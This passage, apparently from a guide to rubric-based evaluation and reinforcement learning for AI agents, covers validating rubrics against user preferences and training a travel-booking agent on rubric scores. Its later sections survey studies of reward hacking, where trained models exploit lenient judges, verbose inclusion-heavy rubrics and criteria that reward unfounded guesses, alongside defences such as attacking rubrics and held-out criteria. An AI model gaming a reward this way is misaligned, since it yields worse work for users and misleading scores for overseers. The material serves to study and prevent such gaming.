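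To test whether a rubric predicts overall preferences, the team shows users two runs of the same task and, before showing them any criteria, asks which run they would rather have had. The rubric should match more of these choices than guessing, which would match 50%, and more than a judge that compares the runs without a rubric, or it isn't worth making. Disagreement between users limits how well any shared rubric can do. If a share m of users prefers the more popular run in each pair, two users make the same choice with probability m² + (1 − m)². When that probability is 75%, m is about 85%, so even a rubric that always predicted the majority's choice would get about 15% of individual choices wrong. Small tests are also imprecise. A rubric that matches 68 of 100 independent choices has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 76%.

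To test whether the rubric distinguishes between agents, the team can run one version of the travel agent that asks before paying and one that doesn't. Their scores should differ mainly on the approval criterion. The team also needs two versions that differ only in ways users don't care about, such as phrasing, and these should get the same score.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven model judges on edited scientific claims rather than agents' runs. The judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence. With all the judges set to be similarly stable, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that didn't change the right answer. When human annotators said an edit did change the right answer, the verdicts changed only 31.9% of the time. Stability alone doesn't show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that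 gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Researchers can check whether they misread participants' remarks by going back to the same participants. Participants first rate each run without seeing its score. The researchers then show them the scores, after changing some to catch participants who agree too easily.

They can also say which criteria are essential. Aich and colleagues used the content validity ratio, a measure from 1975, to summarise such votes:

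ratio = (votes for essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If 9 of 10 participants call approval before payment essential, its ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. If only 3 call showing the options essential, its ratio is −0.4, and a rubric that weights showing the options above approval needs review. Aich and colleagues used a panel of simulated experts, but real participants are a better panel for a rubric about what users value.

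Comparing the test results can help locate a fault in the rubric. A rubric that predicts users' new comments but not their preferences may have the right criteria with the wrong weights. If a rubric gives different scores to two agents that users like equally, it has detected a real difference that doesn't matter to them.

### What users, coaches and a model valued in coaching agents

In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from users, health experts and a language model. They interviewed 11 coaches about good practice and built five coaching agents on the same model. Two mostly asked questions, two combined questions with timely recommendations, and one mostly gave advice. In each pair, one agent had instructions based on the coaches' views, such as exploring the user's goals and motivation.

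Thirty-one users each talked to all five agents about a concern they had picked from a list, such as poor sleep. After each conversation, they answered 19 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the coaches and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same questions from the 155 transcripts. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical ratings and equals 1 when they are identical. Srinivas and colleagues treat values above 0.4 as fair agreement.

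| Subject of the questions | Users and coaches | Users and model | Coaches and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational support | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The model's scores matched users' scores most closely on goal setting, yet none of the goal-setting questions had a significant relationship with users' satisfaction. Users were more satisfied with agents they found realistic and engaging, that handled their feedback well, and that gave them confidence they could change. A team that kept only the criteria with the best agreement would therefore have kept goal setting and dropped criteria that were related to satisfaction.

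The coaches' ratings were closer to the users' than the model's were, except on motivational support. Some of that advantage probably came from averaging three coaches' ratings, which reduces random error, while the model gave only one rating per question. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old, and a current one might do better.

The coaches had recommended exploring motivation, but users who said an agent had helped them do this were less satisfied, once the analysis accounted for their other answers. Srinivas and colleagues think the least popular agent explains this result, so it isn't enough to conclude that users dislike the topic. The coach-based instructions produced both the most and the least popular agent. The most popular, which also made timely recommendations, was in the top two for 61% of users, compared with 3% for the least popular, which mostly asked questions. Users had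 to break off 71% of their conversations with the latter because it reached no natural end, though some praised its questions.

Both agents would score well on a criterion such as "explores the user's motivation." A criterion about making a recommendation once the agent knows enough would be more likely to separate them. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* later also collected separate ratings from users and coaches, which is sensible because averaging them would hide this kind of disagreement.

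### Human-written and model-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics predict people's preferences as well as human-written ones do, using 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judges were 27 percentage points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with the annotators' rubrics. This gap strengthens the case for running a formative study.

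Models had particular trouble with requirements that the request left unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics may be smaller on ordinary pairs of answers, because the researchers chose hard ones, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Most judges without a rubric scored between 40% and 50% on these pairs, no better than guessing.

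*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics written by a small model, Qwen3-14B, with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. By the paper's similarity measure, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the model's criteria matched none of the physicians'. Scores for the same answers under the two sets of rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.43. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55. Training it to imitate physicians' rubrics made its wording much more like theirs, but raised the correlation only to 0.46.

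Part of the gap may come from the model mistakenly assigning negative points to good behaviour. In a printed example about a woman in labour at a rural health post, the model's rubric has five criteria with positive points and five with negative points, but all five negative ones describe good behaviour, such as avoiding home treatment without professional care. An answer that met every criterion would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Similar mistakes could help explain why answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'. A program can't easily catch this mistake, but a person scoring one good answer by hand would notice it immediately.

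A rubric written by people doesn't necessarily match what users value. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general criteria written by people predicted preferences between research reports barely better than chance. Criteria that a model wrote for each request did much better, especially after the model was trained on human preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a significantly higher win rate for its own automated rubrics than for human-written ones. Specific criteria and evidence of what people prefer seem to matter more than who writes the rubric.

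Evaluations should also separate similarity to an expert's rubric from success at predicting preferences. *Rubricon* (2026) measures similarity using rank correlations with expert rubrics, and tests prediction against RubricBench's human choices. None of these studies tested rubrics built from users' remarks about agents, so they don't show how much a formative study would add. A team can find out by having a model write a rubric from the task alone, then comparing its predictions with those of the rubric built from users' remarks on the same pairs of runs.

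### What questionnaire development adds

Psychologists have long had to show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) follows their methods to measure perceived value alignment, which it defines as how far a person, after observing an agent, thinks it shares their values, goals and preferences.

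The researchers collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated each item's relevance, which reduced the set to 106. About 600 people then each watched or read one of six scenarios, such as a household robot at work, and rated how much they agreed with all 106 items.

The researchers then used factor analysis to group items whose ratings moved together, treating each group as a sign of one underlying quality. They settled on two groups. Value understanding covers whether the agent seems to grasp what matters to the user, with items such as "can put itself in my shoes". Value manifestation covers whether its actions reflect this, with items such as "led me away from what I wanted", which counts against the agent. They tested this grouping on about 255 new people and dropped two weak or repetitive items, leaving 13.

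They also compared agents that should score differently. In one pair of scenarios, a travel agent either planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistook the destination for London, Ontario and ignored the budget. In the other, a driverless car turned left either carefully or riskily. Value manifestation scores differed by 0.96 and 0.81 standard deviations respectively, and value understanding scores by 0.45 and 0.24. A rubric team can use such figures to decide how many runs its own test needs. To detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations four times out of five, it needs about 26 runs of each agent, and about 270 to detect a difference of 0.24.

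It is less certain that the scale measures two distinct qualities. Two formal rules suggested six or eight groups of items, but the researchers chose two after looking at a plot. All eight value understanding items are worded positively and the five value manifestation items negatively. People often respond differently to positive and negative wording, which could account for part of the split. Participants also watched or read about agents instead of using them.

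Factor analysis of a judge's marks could help a rubric team find overlapping criteria. The analysis needs many varied runs, and the team should repeat it on new runs. But the team shouldn't copy the practice of dropping items that have little connection with the rest, because that would remove criteria for rare but serious faults. The scale is more useful as an independent measure. Users can fill in its six-item short form after a run, and the team can check whether runs with higher rubric scores also get higher user ratings.

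### Whether criteria can capture good judgement

A rubric that fails these tests may need better criteria, but some of what users value may be hard to express as criteria. The education researcher Royce Sadler made this case about university marking in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Markers sometimes judge a piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on each criterion, or ordinary although it does well on all of them. Any list leaves out some criteria, and one of those may be decisive for a particular piece. Criteria also overlap, so adding up separate marks may not reproduce the overall judgement. Sadler preferred markers to judge the work as a whole first and then explain their judgement using whichever criteria were relevant.

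For instance, a user travelling to a funeral might find the travel agent tactless for suggesting sights near the hotel, even though the agent met every criterion. The team can add a criterion to cover this, but on Sadler's view other trips will reveal more omissions.

Giving reasons may also change what people prefer. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The average correlation with the tasters' rankings was 0.55 for students who just tasted the jams before rating them, and 0.11 for students who also analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and adjust their preferences to fit. Participants in a formative study could do the same, since they have to give reasons throughout.

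The jam experiment is weaker evidence against rubrics than it first appears. Its standard was the ratings of trained tasters, who aren't an authority on what students enjoy. The tasters had also rated separate qualities such as sweetness, so the standard itself came from analysis. And a user can explain an objection to an unapproved payment by pointing to it, which is easier than explaining a taste. Asking for reasons is more likely to change judgments of qualities such as tact. To check for this, researchers can ask half the participants for reasons before they choose between two runs and the other half only afterwards. If the two halves prefer different runs, asking for reasons first has probably affected the choice.

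Sadler's argument is harder to answer, because no list of criteria is complete. But other people can dispute and correct a written criterion, while an overall score of 6 out of 10 gives them nothing specific to check. Aich and colleagues could find rubrics with backward weights only because someone had written the weights down. Overall judgements can also be wrong. In RubricBench, judges without rubrics made mistakes on answers that looked better than they were.

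The team can keep users' overall ratings separate from the rubric scores and read the runs where the two differ most. If several users dislike runs that score well, their reasons may suggest a missing criterion. A low rating still records a problem when users can't explain what it is.

### What users can't observe

Users' remarks and overall ratings can't reflect behaviour that users don't know about. For this reason, Hegemann and colleagues measure only perceived alignment. The table gives examples for the travel agent and lists other sources that could supply the missing criteria.

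| What users may miss | Example | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side effects | The agent leaves a passport scan in a public folder | Security specialists, and a comparison of files before and after the run |
| Errors they can't recognise | The agent gives wrong visa advice | Immigration experts and official rules |
| Delayed harm | A thief uses card details that the agent exposed months earlier | Incident reports and later follow-up |
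| Harm to others | The agent reserves rooms at four hotels and cancels three at the last minute | The hotels, consumer law and company policy |

Users would probably object to the exposed passport if they knew about it, so researchers can show them the folder and ask. Showing them the hotel cancellations may not help, because users get a wider choice of rooms while the hotels bear the cost. In an example from Hegemann and colleagues, an email assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency, although the user would have granted it. Even if the user had been happy with the refusal, it would have affected the student, who would have had no say in a rubric drawn only from the assistant's users.

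A rubric can pass all four tests and still miss these problems, because the tests depend on users' judgements and on differences the team already knows about. The team should therefore record where each criterion came from and consult sources other than users before it finalizes the rubric. Criteria that protect other people also need a minimum standard that high user ratings can't offset.

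## Training agents on rubric scores, and how agents exploit the gaps

A somewhat inaccurate rubric can still be useful for measurement, but its errors matter more in training, because reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scored well by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without delivering what the score was meant to measure.

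Suppose a team trains the travel-booking agent on three criteria: it asks before paying (weight 5), finishes the booking (weight 4) and reports all the changes it made (weight 3).

### Turning marks into a reward

The simplest reward is a weighted sum. Shan and Shao give it as the standard form, in which the judge's mark s on each of K criteria counts in proportion to its weight w:

sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

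An agent that asks and books but leaves a change out of its report earns 5 + 4 = 9. The normalised form is the weighted average from earlier sections, which here is 9/12, or 0.75:

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) normalise rewards so that they are comparable between tasks with different numbers of criteria. They also tested an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1.

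If the judge gives a single score, the team doesn't have to set exact weights, and the score may reflect something the rubric doesn't mention, such as a string of pointless questions. But the team can't correct a bad score by changing a weight.

### One training step

Most of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so copies of one agent will behave differently. Suppose four copies of the travel agent receive the same request.

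| Agent | What it did | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked before paying and booked, but left a seat change out of its report | 9 | 0.75 | +0.29 |
| B | Asked 14 needless questions, then got approval, booked and reported every change | 12 | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| C | Booked without asking, and reported every change | 7 | 0.58 | −0.48 |
| D | Got approval, but the booking failed and it didn't report that it had changed the dates | 5 | 0.42 | −1.26 |

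The advantage shows how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average here is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.22. The training program adjusts the model to make what A and B wrote and did more likely and what C and D did less likely, with the largest changes for the largest advantages. The adjusted model then attempts new requests, and the process repeats. Dividing every reward in a group by 12 leaves the advantages unchanged, so with GRPO the normalised form mainly helps people compare scores across tasks.

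Many systems also discourage the model from moving too far from where it started. In the version that Shan and Shao describe, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

KL measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty slows down useful changes as well as strange ones.

B's advantage applies to its whole run, so this step also makes the 14 questions more likely. Training would probably keep favouring this habit, because an agent that asks about everything is more likely to ask about the payment. If the questions had no effect on the score, the increase would even out over many steps, since some low-scoring runs would contain needless questions too.

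### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for the medical questions and o3-mini wrote those for the science questions, both working from reference answers. They wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. When the researchers used a weighted sum, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. At each training step, the small model answered each question 16 times and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

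The method with a single score for the whole rubric worked best overall. Compared with training on a judge's rating without any rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by 7%, both in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the model improved because it hardly depends on a judge.

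One list of general criteria for every question did worse than criteria written for each question. This favours adding the facts of each trip to users' general criteria before training on them.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of criteria. They trained on part of HealthBench, where physicians had written the original rubrics, and tested on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| Training signal | Score |
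|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model could see a good answer. Nobody has a reference answer for how often a particular customer wants a travel agent to check in, so a model writing that rubric alone would have to work without one, as in the third row. Users' remarks could supply some of the missing information, but this experiment didn't test that.

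In a smaller run for *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex written instructions, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, at a total cost of about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

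On 81 prompts kept out of training, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, up from 0.756. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the version by its results on the same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini judged newly generated answers, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used a rubric to improve an agent, a small Llama model, without training it. The agent first reviewed ten scientific papers with only a one-line instruction. Another model read which criteria the reviews had failed and rewrote the instruction. The agent's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 it earned with expert-curated instructions. With a different judge and fresh reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, below the 0.78 for the expert-curated instructions. Rewriting instructions is a low-effort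 first step for a team with a new rubric, but the smaller gain is a reason to check the result with a second judge here too.

### Rewards that don't add up points

Runs that behave quite differently can earn the same number of points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to separate them with a method from educational testing, which they call Rubric Response Theory. It treats a rubric like an exam and estimates the overall quality, z, that best explains which criteria a run passed and failed. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good runs from bad ones. The probability that a run passes is

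P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A run whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the criterion and updates its predictions as the model improves. The method then finds the z that makes the observed marks most probable, with a pull towards an average of zero, and uses it as the reward.

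Suppose finishing the booking is easy (b = −1), asking before paying is of medium difficulty (0), and reporting every change is hard (1). All three criteria have equal weight and a discrimination of 1, and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 pulls the estimates towards zero. One agent asks and books but leaves something out of its report. Another asks and reports every change but never finishes the booking. Both score two points out of three, but the first agent's estimated quality is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, because a good agent would rarely fail an easy criterion.

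On four collections of written tasks, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria after training with this method than with the ordinary weighted average. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. There was only one training run for each condition, so the advantage isn't firmly established. The collections included Gunjal and colleagues' science set, with criteria written by a model, and RubricBench, with criteria written by human annotators.

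The method suits a user-derived rubric less well than an exam. It assumes that a better run is more likely to pass every criterion, but an agent that asks more reliably before it pays may also ask more needless questions. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one measure of quality. The method also replaces the weights that users helped to set with difficulty and discrimination when it calculates the reward. A rare act that users can't forgive, such as emailing a passport to the wrong hotel, could then count for little if it is unrelated to how well the agent does otherwise.

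The clearer benefit is faster training. The same model can predict which criteria will be most informative, so the judge can skip the others. A model trained with only half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained the ordinary way with all of them, and each training step took about a quarter less time on the two collections where the researchers measured it. For an agent whose runs are tens of thousands of tokens long, the time saved could matter more than the 1.7 points.

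### Whether people prefer the trained agent

All of these results come from model judges or answer keys. To test training on users' criteria directly, researchers would collect criteria from users, train an agent on them, and ask other users to compare the trained and untrained agents' runs without knowing which was which.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) did something close to the last step in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*. They trained simulated agents to follow written instructions about how to do their tasks. In a rescue game, the agent had to deliver all the supplies of one type before switching to another, and avoid hazards while carrying them. In a kitchen game, it had to chop ingredients in a set order. GPT-4o turned the instructions into reward programs. One version rewarded individual actions, and the other added a separate reward for the choice of each subtask, which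 could depend on the previous subtask.

Thirty members of the public, 15 for each game, watched videos of the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. The raters didn't know which method had produced which agent. In the rescue game, agents with the two-level reward averaged 4.64 overall and the others 3.46. For chopping in the right order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

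The results suggest that ordinary people can notice an improvement in how an agent works, and that the reward must account for earlier steps when the instruction does. But the researchers wrote the instructions, and the participants judged whether the agents obeyed them, which doesn't show whether anyone wanted the supplies delivered in that order. The videos also showed only agents that completed the task.

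AutoLibra's web agent, described earlier, was trained on runs selected using attributes drawn from comments, but the researchers wrote the comments themselves and didn't test whether users liked the trained agent. Shan and Shao list several other agents trained with rubrics, including AdaRubric, which derives its criteria from the task description. This work doesn't show whether users would prefer a travel agent trained on their own complaints, so a team that trains one should plan to run that comparison itself.

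### When the judge credits what the rubric does not

A trained agent can exploit a judge that marks criteria as met when they aren't. It can also exploit a rubric that omits something important, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. A team needs to know which has happened, since a better judge would fix only the first problem.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-generated rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

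Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated how many of them were wrong, in the panel's view:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
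|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the model was getting better at fooling the judge, because once a model stops improving, more of the new credits will be random mistakes by the judge. But the model's score on HealthBench, an outside test, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

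The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted something related to the criterion instead of what it required. With the travel agent, a judge might make the first mistake by accepting a price without the cancellation terms, the second by assuming the user knows about a date change because the new dates appear in the confirmation, and the third by counting "I found you a good fare" as giving the total price.

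GPT-OSS-120B made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. It is therefore worth choosing a better judge, and splitting multi-part criteria before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training has stopped helping without paying for a panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and checked how likely the same model would be to write those answers with only the question in front of it:

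gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

A gap near zero means the model already answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap reached its lowest point within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weaker judge, this happened well before the end of training, though the judge's own scores gave no reason to stop. But the gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because it only measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric it was given.

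### When the rubric omits what users care about

Training the medical model with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still led to a worse result. The panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance, 2.91 on conciseness and 1.02 on overall quality. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

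The decline may have come from the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular format, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether rubrics with a different balance would have prevented the decline.

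No people took part in the comparison, so patients might have liked the longer answers. The result still deserves some weight, because the judges had no rubric and preferred the original model's shorter answers, whereas the RubricBench tests described earlier suggested that such judges tend to favor long, well-formatted ones.

Agent B in the training step is an example of the same kind of failure. The judge was right to give B 12 out of 12, because B asked before paying, finished the booking and reported everything. But none of the three criteria covers needless questions. The user had to answer 14 of them and would probably have preferred agent A, whose only fault was leaving a seat change out of its report.

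### Rubrics that reward unfounded answers

A criterion can also reward something it shouldn't. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with questions that nobody could answer from the evidence supplied. One called for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, and its results for hospital patients were very uncertain. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

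In the full test, 11 models each wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer made claims the evidence didn't support but still scored at least as well as an honest answer. The best model had 8% of its rubrics exploited, and the worst had 26%.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the claims. On the same set of 45 rubrics and answers, three checkers gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The study didn't train any agents, so it shows that a determined attacker can find these faults, but not how often an agent would learn to use them. On 45 of the hardest questions, rubrics written to reflect what the evidence could support were never exploited, so a safe rubric was possible even for these questions.

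Users' remarks could easily produce a criterion like the one in the ivermectin rubric. If several people complain that the travel agent was vague about refunds, someone might write the criterion "the agent says clearly whether the hotel is refundable". When the hotel's website doesn't say, this criterion gives full marks to an agent that guesses and none to one that admits it doesn't know. The anchor should also give full marks for saying that the website doesn't state the terms. Before training, the team can test every criterion on a few runs where the information is missing or the request is impossible.

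### Penalties for known faults

The most direct response to agent B is to deduct 4 points for needless questions. B then scores (12 − 4)/12 = 8/12, below A's 9/12.

That calculation follows Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, which subtracts penalties and divides by only the positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding a penalty, which makes the total 16 and the scores 13/16 for A and 12/16 for B. The two formulas usually produce the same advantages in GRPO, but they differ for very poor runs because Rao and Callison-Burch's formula sets negative scores to zero. Under that formula, an agent that fails all three criteria gets 0 whether or not it also asks needless questions, so training doesn't discourage those questions. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, avoiding them would raise the agent's score from 0 to 4/16.

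Ranking B below A isn't enough to discourage B's behaviour. GRPO compares each run with the group's average. With the penalty, the four agents have 9, 8, 7 and 5 points, an average of 7.25. B's advantage falls from +1.45 to +0.51 but stays positive, so this training step would make B's behaviour somewhat more common.

A penalty of more than 5 would put B below the average. It would also put B below C, which paid without asking, and most users would probably rather answer 14 questions than discover a payment they hadn't approved. The team can keep B ahead of C by also raising the weight for asking before paying. If that weight is 8 and the penalty is 7, A has 12 points, B and D have 8 and C has 7, so B is below the average of 8.75 but still ahead of C. The exact numbers depend on the other runs in the group, so it makes sense to calculate advantages for a few typical groups before training,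 as well as checking the ranking.

A flat penalty also fails to reward partial improvement, since an agent that cuts its needless questions from 14 to two still loses all 4 points. Taking off one point per needless question, up to a limit, would reward more of the improvement. The penalty also needs a precise definition of "needless", like the one in the earlier criterion about repeated questions. Otherwise the agent may learn to stop asking questions altogether, or to put all 14 into one message if the judge counts messages.

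There is little evidence yet that penalties help. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without the pitfall criteria. The researchers suggest that the model that wrote those criteria may have failed to predict the mistakes that mattered. Complaints from a formative study describe faults that an agent has shown, so penalties based on them may work better, though they will cover only faults that somebody has already noticed.

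### Attacking the rubric before training

A team can look for new faults in its rubric by trying to cheat it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. In a simple example from the paper, the response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A judge confirms that the response earns full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The system repeats this for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three rounds in a row with no accepted change.

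Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, the revised rubrics had 77.1% accuracy in identifying the better of two responses, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The improvement didn't come from much longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a response that contained them.

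Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics from RubricArmor and from other methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but their lead over the best competing method was often small. The lead remained when the researchers corrected for length and formatting, and they describe this as indirect evidence that the revised rubrics reduce reward hacking.

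For the travel agent, an attacking model could probably produce a run like B's. The weak point is the model that decides whether the defect is serious, because it may underestimate how much 14 questions annoy users, or may count something users like as a defect. A few users could make that decision instead. They would only have to look at runs that had already scored well on the rubric and say whether they would be happy with each one.

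The attacking model also tests the rubric before the agent trains on it. Over thousands of attempts, the agent may find exploits that the attacking model missed, so the team needs to keep checking during training.

### Checks while the agent is training

One way to do this is to **hold out some criteria**. The judge marks them throughout training, but they don't count towards the reward. If the reward rises while the held-out marks fall, the agent is probably gaining points in ways that worsen something users wanted. For example, the team could train on criteria about asking, booking and reporting, and hold out one about needless questions. If the held-out marks fall, the team can add that criterion to the reward, but then it needs to hold out another one for monitoring. Criteria for serious harm should count towards the reward from the start.

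Held-out criteria have to differ in kind from the ones in the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, which was not used in its training. But judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on HealthBench too. HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain, so it largely missed the same decline. Holding out a random third of the travel agent's criteria could miss a similar decline if nearly all the criteria reward the agent for doing more.

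**Overall judgements by people** can catch faults that no criterion covers. The team can regularly repeat the preference test from the previous section, in which users choose between a run by the current agent and one by the original without knowing which is which. A large reversal shows up in a small number of comparisons. If users prefer the current agent in only 9 of 30 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its true share is about 15% to 49%, all below half, which is reason enough to stop training and find out why. Smaller declines need many more comparisons. Judges without a rubric could screen runs between these checks, if the team has confirmed that they tend to agree with its users.

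**Returning to users during training** can also change the rubric's criteria. Criteria drift is likely at this stage because training is meant to produce new behaviour. The users in the formative study may never have seen an agent ask 14 needless questions, because the untrained agent didn't. The most useful runs to show users are those with the highest rewards and those with a habit that has recently become common, along with a few random runs.

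If users object to the questions, the team can add a penalty, then check the judge on newly labelled runs and re-score saved runs, as after any other change to the rubric. If the agent already asks needless questions in almost every run, going back to a version saved before this became common may work better than continuing to train the current one. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so if all the copies ask 14 questions, the penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't change the advantages.
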